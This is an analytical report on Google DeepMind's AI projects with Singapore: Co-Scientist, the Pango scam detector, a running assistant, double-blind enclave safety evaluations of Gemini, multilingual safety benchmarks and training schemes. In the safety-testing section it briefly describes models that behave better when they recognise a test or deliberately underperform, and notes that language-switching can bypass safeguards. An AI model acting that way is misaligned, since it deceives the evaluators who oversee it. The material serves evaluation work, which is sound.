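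Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes most of the hypotheses in the Nature paper as straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". This is true of the drug tests, and probably explains why they were feasible. A laboratory can test five drugs on cells fairly quickly, while testing a new theory of how a disease begins might take a decade. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests the suitably modest conclusion that the system produced candidates that gained support in laboratory tests guided by experts. The evidence is therefore for scientists working with an AI system, not for the system alone.

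### Whether the ideas were new

Critics have argued that some of these discoveries were already in the literature. Steven O'Reilly of the British biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that all the liver drugs were well known to reduce scarring. "There is nothing new here," he said, as quoted by Futurism. The New Scientist article, *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, also questioned whether the early examples showed that the system could produce novel hypotheses.

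Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they acknowledge very limited evidence from earlier experiments that it reduced fibrosis in rodents. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the scarcity of earlier research as a strength, describing one of the drugs as a needle in a haystack because only "a handful of papers" had linked it to fibrosis.

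O'Reilly is right that the drugs weren't new to the field, and Google's early publicity should have been clearer about this. But a neglected idea can still be useful. One of Peltz's own targets also had support from mouse studies, and the drug against it had no effect in the liver tissue. The literature contains many leads like these, and a tool that picks out the better ones would save laboratories time and money. A comparison of five targets can't establish whether Co-Scientist does this reliably.

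The same objection applies to the gene-transfer result. The Imperial team had published a paper in 2023 on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist had access to it. The researchers had assumed at the time that the tails came only from viruses infecting the same cell, which may have delayed their finding the answer. José Penadés, one of the team's leaders, told New Scientist that everything the system needed "was already published, but in different bits".

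Penadés still found the system valuable. In comments quoted in *Sparks of Original Thought*, Penadés said it had offered four other hypotheses, all sensible, including one that the team had never thought of and was now working on. If that hypothesis holds up, it would be better evidence of originality than the widely reported match.

Gottweis and colleagues call KIRA6 a "completely novel" candidate for leukaemia, but Co-Scientist's review rated the idea's novelty as only moderate. The review mentioned earlier studies of the drug's target in leukaemia, though not with KIRA6. However, the system can miss earlier work because it relies on open-access papers. It also has access to few reports of failed experiments, since scientists rarely publish them, so it may recommend something that another laboratory has already tried without success.

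### What the "governed environment" is meant to protect

A*STAR could fill some of that gap with its own records. For example, if a chemist there had 400 failed recipes for a catalyst, Co-Scientist could use them to avoid repeating the failures and perhaps to identify what they have in common. Competitors would want those recipes too, so A*STAR needs to control where they go.

Neither the joint release nor Google's post lists the controls in the "governed environment" promised to A*STAR. Such an environment generally restricts who can open each dataset, records what they do with it and limits what can leave the system. A*STAR's contract should also state whether Google can keep the data or use it to train models.

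A research goal typed into Co-Scientist, or the hypotheses it returns, could reveal what A*STAR is working on. Inventors generally have to apply for a patent before they disclose an invention, so a leak before then could make the agency lose its patent rights. The agents also search the web, and a query that mentions an unpublished compound would send that information outside the agency. For its most sensitive projects, A*STAR could have the system search only a local copy of the literature, although the agents would then miss the newest papers.

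The NRF's trainees may need separate rules, because A*STAR's controls won't cover them if they use the public tool. In that case, a workshop would be a good place to explain what they shouldn't type into the tool.

Google has its own restrictions to prevent misuse. It tested whether Co-Scientist could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and added classifiers that flag unethical research goals. These precautions are sensible, but they could obstruct legitimate research on dangerous pathogens, much as Google's default filters blocked some test prompts in the agents sandbox. A*STAR should find out early how its scientists can appeal if this happens.

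### Use in Singapore by December 2026

There appear to be no public reports of scientists in Singapore using Co-Scientist. The number of researchers the NRF and Google DeepMind have trained doesn't seem to be public either. Some researchers may well be using the tools already but not have published yet, since six months is a short time to run an experiment and publish it.

Singapore is also funding its own AI research. In *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors*, Lee (2026) describes the Materials Data Foundry, a S$10 million laboratory and one of eight projects in a national AI-for-Science programme. In *Singapore invests S$150 million in AI-driven materials discovery*, Cher (2026) reports that the government announced a S$150 million investment in October in a platform called Marvel-AI. The platform will search for materials in four classes, with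 uses in areas such as energy and chemicals.

These programmes are separate from the Google partnership, but they may affect how useful Co-Scientist is in Singapore. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. An A*STAR team could collect a hundred plausible hypotheses in a week but have the staff and equipment to test only three.

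A*STAR could use that limited laboratory time to repeat Peltz's comparison on a larger scale. For each project, its scientists would write down their own best candidates before seeing Co-Scientist's, and technicians would test equal numbers of both without knowing the source of each. After testing 50 or 100 candidates from each source, the agency would have a much better idea of whether the tool is worth paying for.

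## Prototype tests of a scam detector and a guide for blind runners

Google DeepMind is working with GovTech on a scam detector and with SG Enable on a running assistant for blind and low-vision athletes. Both use Google's Gemma models. The detector opened for public testing in November 2026 as an Android app called AntiScam Pango. The running assistant was still in development in May, with no announced release date. The main published performance figure is the detector's 89% accuracy, which is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate.

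### How the scam detector works

Scams make up more than half of criminal cases in Singapore and have cost victims over S$4 billion since 2019, according to Posttoday's *สิงค์โปร์จับมือ Google พัฒนาโมเดล AI ตรวจจับสแกมเมอร์ผ่านข้อความ* (2026). The Thai news site attributes about 80% of this to scammers who win their victims' trust through conversation. Many of these conversations happen on WhatsApp and other apps with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so a company or government can't scan the messages on its servers.

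The detector gets around this by working on the recipient's phone, where the messages are readable. In *On-Device AI Against Scams*, Geewax and de Andrés (2026) summarise the design as "zero cloud data egress", meaning no chat data goes to the cloud. GovTech and Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemma, an existing Google model, by training it further for this task. In *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams*, Siew (2026) reports that the developers use local data so the model can spot people impersonating Singapore's banks, public institutions and well-known figures. They also plan to keep training it as scammers change their methods.

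The training data came from de-identified scam reports, according to Posttoday. A model also needs examples of harmless conversations to distinguish them from scams, and Posttoday doesn't explain where the developers got these. If the harmless examples were artificial, or didn't resemble how Singaporeans write to their friends, the model could flag a lot of ordinary chat as fraud.

Posttoday and Lianhe Zaobao's *用AI分析手机聊天示警诈骗 政府科技局推新应用Pango* (2026) together give a fairly clear picture of how the app works:

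1. A message arrives by SMS, WhatsApp or Telegram, and the app reads the text in the phone's notification.
2. A general check, which uses little power, looks for signs of risk.
3. If it finds any, the AI model analyses the conversation, linking consecutive messages from the same sender.
4. If the conversation looks like a scam, a warning appears on the screen and explains which content is suspicious.

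The signs include someone posing as an official, pressing for a quick decision, or asking for a one-time password or financial details. Linking the messages helps because a scam may look harmless at first. For example, a stranger might apologise for texting the wrong number, chat pleasantly for a week, mention a part-time job and then ask for a S$200 deposit. A friend might send any one of these messages, but the sequence is suspicious.

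The user decides whether to continue, because the app doesn't block or delete anything. Google Messages, the company's texting app, already gives similar on-device warnings for ordinary texts, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. Pango's main additions are WhatsApp, Telegram and the local training.

### Messages the detector misses

Reading notifications lets the app check encrypted chats, but it can miss messages. According to Pango's help page *Are there messages the app might miss?*, the app may not scan a message if the user has muted the chat or is already reading the conversation when the message arrives. The second gap is serious because a victim exchanging messages with a fake police officer probably has the chat open, so the app may miss the request for money.

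The app also reads only the preview text of new messages and can't open the chat history, according to Pango's page on permissions. It therefore probably has access to little of what the user writes back, so the model may lack strong evidence of a scam, such as "Okay, I've sent the money."

Pango mainly recognises English text, according to Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026). That would leave many older Singaporeans who chat in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil less protected. Pango's developers also recommend a newer phone with at least 8GB of memory, which rules out many cheap phones. There is no iPhone version, because Apple doesn't let apps read notification text in the same way.

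Phone calls are another gap, because Pango could help only if the scammer later switched to text. *AI Aunty*, a project on a government hackathon site, reports that 82% of government-impersonation scams begin with a call.

### What the 89% figure could mean

Posttoday reports that the detector was 89% accurate in issuing warnings and identifying scammers. It doesn't describe the test data or give a false-alarm rate, and neither seems to be available elsewhere. The figure could mean that the detector classified 89% of all test chats correctly, that it caught 89% of the scams, or that 89% of its warnings were right.

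The difference comes from how rare scams are among the chats on a phone. Suppose, as an illustration, that one chat in 1,000 is a scam, and that the detector is right 89% of the time on both scams and harmless chats. Among 100,000 chats, the detector would catch 89 of the 100 scams. It would also wrongly flag 11% of the 99,900 harmless chats, or 10,989. Only 89 of its 11,078 warnings would be correct, or about one in 124.

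The general formula is:

Share of warnings that are correct = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of chats that are scams, c is the share of scams the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless chats it wrongly flags. In the table, p and c stay the same and only f changes.

| Harmless chats wrongly flagged | False alarms per 100,000 chats | Scams caught | Warnings that are correct |
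|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10,989 | 89 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 89 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 89 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 89 | 90% |

The detector catches the same number of scams in every row, but the false alarm rate differs. At the 11% rate in the first row, someone with 20 active chats a week would get about two false alarms a week, which would make the detector a nuisance. It would be excellent at the 0.01% rate in the last row, with about one false alarm every ten years.

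Overall accuracy is the least useful of the three possible meanings, because an app that never warned anyone would classify 99.9% of chats in this example correctly. GovInsider's *Meet Singapore's latest weapon against scams* reported an accuracy of 95% for ScamShield, the government's older anti-scam app. This doesn't show that ScamShield is better than Pango, because the two apps do different jobs and their developers may have measured accuracy differently.

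The real detector could do much better than the first row because it has two stages. If the general check passed on every scam but only 1% of harmless chats, the AI model would receive 100 scams and 999 harmless chats. With the same 89% accuracy, it would give 89 correct warnings and about 110 false ones, so 45% of its warnings would be right. That figure is probably too high, since the harmless chats that pass the general check would be the ones that most resemble scams, such as a real bank asking a customer to act quickly. The 89% might also already cover both stages, in which case the general check wouldn't improve on it.

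### What false alarms do to users

Singaporeans have seen false scam warnings before. *Some users in SG confused as SMSes from legitimate firms get flagged* (The Star, 2023) describes a financial adviser, Tan Zhi Liang, who bought flights from Trip.com and received a verification text labelled "likely scam". Tan stopped worrying after confirming the booking. Texts from the games platform Steam and two insurers had the same label. One such mistake does little harm, but people who see many may start to ignore the warnings.

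GovTech's *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots*, a profile of one of its officers, notes that being too aggressive "generates false positives that erode trust", while being too cautious lets real scams through.

In Pango, a user who gets a false alarm can tap "Mark as Safe". According to Pango's *What happens if a safe message gets flagged by mistake?*, this puts the sender on a list whose messages the app won't flag again. This is convenient, but it undermines another of the app's protections. Pango normally checks messages from saved contacts too, because, as Pango's *Will the app warn me about someone in my contacts?* explains, a scammer may have taken over a contact's account. If a woman marks her brother as safe and someone later hijacks his account, she will get no warning. A scammer who has won a victim's trust could also ask the victim to tap the button. The exemption would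 be safer if it expired after a few weeks or didn't cover requests for money and passwords.

The list of safe senders stays on the phone, so GovTech doesn't automatically learn about false alarms from it. Users can share aggregated information about the scam patterns the app detects, but this option is off by default. These privacy protections make it harder to find out how well the detector works. GovTech could recruit a few hundred volunteers to record every warning for two months and note whether it was right. To count missed scams, it would also need to test the app on conversations from confirmed cases. It should report the results separately for each language.

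### The privacy case for keeping the model on the phone

Analysing messages on a user's phone is much better for privacy than uploading them. A central server holding millions of people's chats would attract hackers, and a future government might want to search it for something other than scams. Josephine Teo told Singapore International Cyber Week in October that the approach offers "stronger protection while preserving privacy", as Siew reports.

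The developers' promises are fairly specific. Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?* lists only scam reports, which the user chooses to send, and optional analytics, which exclude message contents. The app can scan offline, so a user could turn off the phone's data and still get warnings about SMS messages. Independent researchers could also monitor what the app sends when it is online.

A report contains the message and the sender's number or handle. According to Pango's *What exactly gets sent when I report a message?*, the app masks any national identity number it finds and shows the user what it will send. Users should check this carefully, because they can't withdraw a report afterwards.

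The remaining concern is that users give a government app standing permission to read their private messages. Notifications can contain medical news, bank codes and messages from people who never agreed to the scanning. An update could change what the app does with this access, and most users wouldn't examine the new version. It would help to publish the code and have outsiders audit each major release.

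Pango also saves copies of the messages it scans so that users can review them. Users can keep the copies for 7, 14 or 28 days, according to Pango's *How long are scanned messages saved on my phone?*. The recommended setting is 14 days. The copies stay on the phone, but they could expose someone whose partner knows the passcode, particularly if the sender had deleted the original messages or set them to disappear. Saving only the messages that triggered a warning would be a more private default.

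Malicious software on the phone is another risk. In a recent series of scams aimed at older people, criminals contacted victims on WhatsApp and persuaded them to install a file. Asia News Network's *Singapore Android users lose over US$53,000 in less than 3 months* reports that some victims then found ScamShield missing from their phones. Pango might have warned them during the WhatsApp conversation, but malicious software already running on the phone could presumably remove Pango too.

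The privacy risk seems reasonable for someone who often gets messages from strangers and has a suitable phone, but it's harder to justify for everyone. Pango's help site calls the app "experimental" and recommends ScamShield for most people.

### The detector's release and the May agreement

Press accounts disagree about when the detector became available, but 4 November is the more convincing date. Lianhe Zaobao reports that GovTech launched the app that day, when Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at MDDI, asked the public to try it and give feedback. Posttoday gives 14 October, the day of the announcement, but CNA's *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices* (2026) described the tool that day as still in development. The app is still a public test, but anyone with a suitable Android phone can now download it free from Google Play. GovTech may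 eventually build some of its features into ScamShield, which had 1.61 million installations by MDDI's latest count.

The detector doesn't appear to be a formal part of the National AI Partnership. It isn't among the projects in the May release, and Siew presents it as an extension of Google's earlier work with Singapore on cybersecurity and scams. The unpublished memorandum might be broad enough to cover it, since the detector involves the same company, ministry and agency, but it would be wrong to count it as a fulfilled promise of the May agreement.

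### The running assistant

The May release does mention the running assistant. Many blind runners train with a sighted guide, often holding opposite ends of a short tether, so they can run only when a guide is free. A reliable assistant would give them more freedom. The release gives no test figures, not even the number of athletes who have tried the assistant, so readers can't judge from it how well the assistant works.

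Google worked on this problem earlier in Project Guideline, which it made public in 2020. A phone at the runner's waist tracked a line painted on the ground, and sounds in the runner's headphones signalled a drift to the left or right. This works only where someone has painted a line. Without one, an assistant would have to find the edges of the path, detect people and obstacles, and select which of them to tell the runner about.

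The assistant would also have to be fast. At 10 kilometres an hour, a runner covers about 2.8 metres a second. If the assistant took half a second to recognise a bollard and another second to say "move left", the runner would have covered another four metres. Short tones or vibrations would be quicker than speech for urgent warnings. Running the model on a device the athlete carries would also prevent a weak mobile signal from delaying the warning.

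False alarms matter here, as they do for the scam detector, because a runner who has to stop for every shadow will soon lose trust in the assistant. But a missed obstacle is more dangerous than a missed scam message, because the runner may have no time to check with anyone else.

A safe test should begin on a closed track, with a sighted guide beside the runner who can take over at once. Testers could put soft obstacles in known places and count how many the assistant misses, much as the agencies planted faults in websites for the agents trial. They should repeat the runs in rain, glare and poor light, and check what happens when the battery dies or something covers the camera. The assistant should tell the runner to stop when it doesn't have a clear view. The tests should also include runners with different kinds of sight loss, because someone who can make out the edge of a path needs different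 help from someone who sees nothing.

Even if guides never had to step in over 300 kilometres of runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one intervention every 100 kilometres. Someone who runs 20 kilometres a week would then face a dangerous moment about every five weeks.

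## Safety tests of Google's models with Singapore's evaluators

In August 2026, Google announced that outside testers, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute, had evaluated a Gemini model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The pilot showed that such a test is practical, but its technical report gives no scores, and the model was already available to the public. In a separate project, Google DeepMind, IMDA and MLCommons are researching safety benchmarks for more languages and cultures. Neither project includes a published right for Singapore to test Google's models before release.

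### Why a private model is hard to test from outside

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. An open model such as Gemma is simple to test because testers can download its weights and ask it the test questions on their own computers. Google keeps Gemini's weights private because they cost a great deal to produce and a thief could misuse them.

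Someone who wants to test Gemini normally sends prompts through Google's API, which reach Google's servers as readable text. Google can promise not to store them, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that such promises depend on trust, and that a private question could still end up in later training data by accident. The alternative is for Google to give the evaluator the model's weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

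This matters to a national testing body because a set of harmful prompts that reflects how Singaporeans speak might take months to write, and one leak could spoil it. Some questions are also sensitive. A government that tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack may not want to reveal which attacks worry it.

### What contamination does to a score

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test's questions. Suppose a model would get 70% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions right without contamination, but its training data included 200 of them and it gets all of those right. It also gets 70% of the other 800 right, which is 560, so its total is 760 and it scores 76%.

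The general formula is:

Reported score = s + (1 − s) × t

Here s is the share of questions the model has seen and t is its true score. The six extra points are too many to explain by chance, which would usually move a score on 1,000 questions by less than three points. They would also rank the model above a better one that scores 75% without having seen any of the questions.

If a model would normally give unsafe answers to 10% of the 1,000 prompts in a safety test, but its developer has unknowingly trained it to refuse 200 of them, the test will show a failure rate of 8%. The model looks a fifth safer, but it may have learned to refuse only those 200 prompts, and a user who rewords one could still get a harmful answer.

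Real models don't always memorize their training data, so the example is close to a worst case, but leaks are common. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leakage in about half of 31 models, and one by Schaeffer and colleagues that found contamination inflated larger models' scores more than smaller models' scores.

Singh and colleagues, whom Trask's team also cites, found that one leading lab had tried 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking site and then published the best score. A company could inflate its score the same way on a test with secret questions unless the tester counted the attempts.

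### How the double-blind evaluation works

Google's solution uses a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory. In principle, even the company that owns the computer can't read what is inside.

The chip also lets outsiders check which software the enclave is running, through a process called attestation. It computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then signs the hash with a key derived from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. A tester can then confirm that the enclave contains the agreed program before sending it anything.

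OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied the program that coordinates the two sides, PySyft. Trask and colleagues describe seven steps:

1. Google prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the tester prepares its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
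3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hash and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can share a mock version, such as a fake model or fake prompts, for the other to practise on.
5. Both upload their real files and code through encrypted connections. They can black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
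7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them.

The blacked-out code in step 5 could secretly copy the prompts and send them to Google. To prevent this, software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, which can't send a message over the internet. A tester can therefore know that the hidden code is harmless without knowing exactly what it does.

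The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. Legal agreements and code review take far more effort, so a second test between the same partners should be easier than the first.

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had tried the method with OpenMined in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the exercise. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had private material to protect. The run took under two hours. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect a company's private model and another organisation's private questions at the same time, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

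### What the pilot tested and reported

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on 27 August. The pilot included two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the first test. It used prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, which covers 12 kinds of hazard. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed and dealt with subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and evaluated the model's answers.

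The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second test with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. This makes it a more direct test of Google's technology by a Singaporean body than anything in the May release. But the release doesn't mention the pilot, and Google's August announcement doesn't present it as part of the National AI Partnership.

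The technical report doesn't give scores for either test, the number of prompts, or how the institute graded the answers. Its main finding is that the procedure worked, so it doesn't show how safely Gemini answers Singaporeans. The testers have good reason to withhold the prompts, but they could publish an overall failure rate without revealing them.

The pilot also doesn't show that the method is ready for Google's largest models. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Google calls "frontier class" but which ran on a single NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. That would take at least 13 such processors, and the enclave would have to protect the connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

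### What the testers still have to trust

An enclave normally protects its users from the company that runs the cloud, which would have to work with the chip's manufacturer to break the protection. But the enclave in this pilot was Google Cloud's Confidential Space, so Google ran the computers that held the questions it wasn't supposed to see.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge most of the remaining weaknesses. The last row of the table and the suggested remedies go beyond their report.

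| What the tester has to trust | Why | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Google's attestation service | It signs and verifies the enclave's report on its own software | A verifier that Google doesn't control |
| The enclave's operating system | Its source code is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact version because that requires private signing keys | A build process that anyone can repeat |
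| Google's code for running the model | It includes proprietary functions that the testers couldn't fully inspect or check against an approved list | Replacing those functions with open ones, or an independent reviewer |
| The chips | Their lowest layers of software are secret, and a leaked manufacturer's key would break the system | Rejecting chips with outdated security software |
| The weights | The tester can't see whether they are the same as those in Google's public product | Putting the same harmless questions to both and comparing the answers |

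Google's own code is the most serious of these gaps, because the approved list was supposed to make hidden code safe. Rewriting the code with open functions would have been too much work for the pilot. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. The report doesn't say whether the Singapore institute did the same.

Even so, the pilot protects well against accidents, which are probably the more likely way for questions to reach a training set. Google's engineers couldn't save the prompts by mistake, as they might with an ordinary API. The pilot protects less well against deliberate cheating, although Google would have had to subvert its own security product and risk serious damage to its reputation.

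Running the next test in another company's cloud would address part of this problem. Google would then have to trust the enclave to protect its weights, much as the testers had to trust it to protect their prompts. If Google is unwilling to do this, testers might reasonably question whether they should trust the enclave either.

The technical report's authorship is another reason for caution. Of its 30 authors, 15 work at Google and one is from the Singapore institute. The 15 include Andrew Trask, who is listed under both Google and OpenMined. Google also gave PySyft some of its early funding. Such ties are common in this field, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about outside evaluators' independence.

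Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for Google to fix safety problems or dispute a grade, because the company can't see which prompts produced harmful answers. To help Google's engineers without exposing the questions, the institute could give them failure rates by subject and language, along with a few new examples that aren't in the test.

### Why a model that is safe in English can fail in Malay or Tamil

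A model learns to refuse harmful requests partly from examples, and developers have far more of these examples in English than in Malay or Tamil. The model may therefore be able to answer a harmful request in Tamil without having learned to refuse it.

Mixed speech is harder still. Singaporeans often combine languages in one sentence, and a model that would refuse a scammer's request in standard English might miss the intention in "Boleh help me write SMS from bank, ask uncle for his OTP?" In IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026), Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs the AI institute at the National University of Singapore, warns that switching languages within a prompt can bypass a model's safeguards.

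A model can also interpret the language of a question correctly but give bad advice because it lacks cultural knowledge. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) gives an example from the project's Singapore data, in which someone asks whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. In Mandarin, "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for attending to someone's funeral, so the gift could offend. A good answer would mention this, but a model trained mostly on Western data might just call the gift thoughtful.

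The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Google helped to found. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the same answer can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on local infrastructure, institutions and the people who might misuse it.

Testers can easily confuse a model's language errors with gaps in its cultural knowledge. If a model gets the clock question wrong in Tamil, the cause may be missing knowledge of the custom or a misreading of the Tamil. Lam Kwok Yan, who heads Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, therefore recommends testing cultural knowledge first in a language the model handles well, and testing other languages afterwards.

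Before the Google pilot, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Japan led a joint exercise to test AI models in ten languages for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, experts translated or checked questions from three existing benchmarks on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). AI models then graded the answers. The languages included Malay and Mandarin but not Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages.

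GovTech also has the *Responsible AI Benchmark*, which gives harmful Singaporean requests to models in four roles, such as a careers adviser and a physics tutor, and records the percentage they correctly refuse. This can help an agency choose a model for a chatbot. However, a model that refused every request would score 100% on this measure, so the agency should also check that the model answers ordinary questions.

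### How the multilingual benchmark is built and scored

IMDA's work with MLCommons began before the National AI Partnership. The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary that promotes AI testing, signed an agreement with MLCommons on 29 May 2024 to develop safety benchmarks. AILuminate, the main result so far, covers text in English and French, with limited coverage of Chinese.

To score a model, testers give it a set of prompts and record its answers, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. Other AI models, trained as evaluators, then label each answer as violating the standard or not. If 30 of 1,000 answers violate it, the failure rate is 3%.

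The newer research adds images and more languages, including Malay and Tamil. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes prompts that local partners develop for their own cultures and native speakers check. A typical prompt might pair the question "Can I drink this?" with a photograph of a bottle of coloured liquid with herbs in it, which could be a local drink, a syrup that needs diluting or cleaning fluid. The question is the same for all three, so a text-only benchmark couldn't test whether the model distinguishes between them.

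*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), published in July, appears to be the first version of this benchmark. Its subtitle includes the name of MLCommons' working group on AI risk and reliability, and its method closely matches the earlier plans. Teams in six places, including India, Bangladesh and Pakistan, wrote prompts in English based on local law, religion and social norms. Translators put the prompts into one or two local languages, and experts checked them. Models answered the prompts, and an AI evaluator graded the answers.

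People who knew the language and culture also graded a subset. Three raters first checked that an item was good enough to use. They then judged the answer's safety and cultural appropriateness separately, giving each a severity score from 1 to 5. The majority decided the label, and a reviewer settled disagreements about severity.

Separating the two judgements is sensible. Praising the clock as a gift is inappropriate but puts nobody in danger, while telling someone to drink cleaning fluid is unsafe anywhere. A combined score would make the two mistakes look similar. But a majority vote can hide disagreement, for example when two raters accept an answer that the third, from a minority community, finds offensive. Publishing the split votes would help reveal such cases.

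Each language also needs its own score. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's prompts are in English and 20% are in Tamil, and a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of the English prompts and 15% of the Tamil ones. Its overall failure rate would be only 4.6%, which understates the risk to a Tamil speaker.

The AI evaluator is another weak point, as the AI judge was in the data-leakage tests, and it may be worse at Tamil than at English. The subset graded by people is therefore essential and should be large enough to estimate the evaluator's error rate in each language.

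In March, MLCommons had more than 7,000 prompts from four places and was aiming for at least six regions and 11 dialects. *Pluralis v0.1* reached six places and eight languages, which is good progress for a first version. The May release from Google and MDDI describes the work only as research and doesn't commit either side to using the benchmark on Gemini.

Google is also helping to write a test that may be used on its own models. Two of the project's three leaders, Lora Aroyo and Alicia Parrish, work at Google DeepMind, and the third works at Microsoft. Their expertise is valuable, and the local teams' control over the prompts limits any one company's influence. But if Google's staff can read all the prompts, a good score for Gemini will be less convincing. MLCommons could withhold some prompts from the companies' staff, as it did with the AILuminate reserve, and run them in an enclave.

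### What these tests leave out

A benchmark like AILuminate can measure how often a model gives harmful answers to a particular set of prompts. If the prompts stay secret, it can also fairly compare a new model with the previous one. MLCommons warns that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness. Experts wrote AILuminate's prompts to be clear and easy to judge, but real users may be vague or try the same request in many different ways.

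Most of these prompts also lead to a single answer, while an agent may take dozens of steps with access to files and accounts. If each step carried an independent 1% chance of a harmful mistake, an agent would have about a 40% chance of making at least one in 50 steps. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the example shows why a low failure rate on single answers doesn't imply a low failure rate on long tasks. The agent trial and the data-leakage tests come closer to testing for this problem, though neither followed an agent for days or weeks. MDDI says IMDA is developing guidelines for testing agents.

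Double-blind testing hides the questions from the company, but the model still receives them and may behave better if it recognises a test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility and on models that deliberately underperform. An enclave at least makes realistic prompts easier to use, because testers can include sensitive details.

The tests may also miss protections or weaknesses in the finished product. A chatbot on a government website might have its own filters, instructions and documents, any of which could change how the model answers. An agency would need to test the whole chatbot, even if the institute had already tested the model inside it.

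### Whether Singapore can test before release or block a model

The published documents don't give Singapore a right to test Gemini before release. Google works with national safety institutes, according to Isaac and colleagues, but the pilot with Singapore's institute used a model already on the market. Singapore was still exploring pre-release access under its June memorandum with Microsoft.

The documents also don't give the institute any power to delay or block a model. The report on the international language tests states that its results are not a judgement on whether a system is fit for release. The AI frameworks and toolkits that JD Supra's *AI Watch* lists for Singapore, such as AI Verify, mainly help organisations check their own systems. General laws on harmful content or personal data could apply to a product, but they don't require new models to be licensed.

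Singapore is also trying to improve the supply of private testers. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* describes a programme, announced on 18 May, under which the AI Verify Foundation will accredit firms that look for weaknesses in AI products before companies deploy them. This should help a hospital or bank find a competent tester, but hiring one is still optional.

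The government's spending is probably its strongest source of influence. It can refuse to use a model that fails the institute's tests, which would protect people who use public services, but not those who use Gemini on their own phones. The refusal would have more effect if the government set the standard in advance, such as a maximum rate of unsafe answers in each official language, and published each model's results against it.

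The pilot has made it easier to ask for early testing. A company might have refused to let Singapore test an unreleased model because the weights could leak, but an enclave greatly reduces that risk. Google could therefore let the institute test its next model for a week before launch without handing over a copy. Google would still have to agree to this and decide what to do if the institute found a serious problem on the last day.

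## Training counts and classroom trials

Google publishes large participant counts for its training programmes in Singapore, but very little about what happened to participants afterwards. According to the joint release, 28,000 people have trained through Skills Ignition SG, the main scheme for jobseekers. The only job figure for the scheme that seems to be public comes from a survey of one cohort in 2022. In schools, teachers get Google's tools, and younger pupils use software that the Ministry of Education built.

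### What the 28,000 people did

Skills Ignition SG began in 2020, when the government feared that people who lost their jobs in the pandemic would stay unemployed for years. It now covers two very different kinds of training.

One programme is a year-long traineeship. According to Google, trainees spend three months in classes and nine months working at Google Singapore, in data analytics, digital marketing or cloud architecture. They receive S$3,000 or S$3,500 a month. Applicants must be citizens or permanent residents, must be unemployed when the programme starts, and may have up to three interviews. Google doesn't promise trainees a job afterwards, but it gives them career coaching and access to employers who have agreed to consider them.

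The other is a set of online certificates on the course platform Coursera. Anyone can enrol without an interview, and a subscription costs US$49 a month. Learners work at their own pace, and many finish in three to six months.

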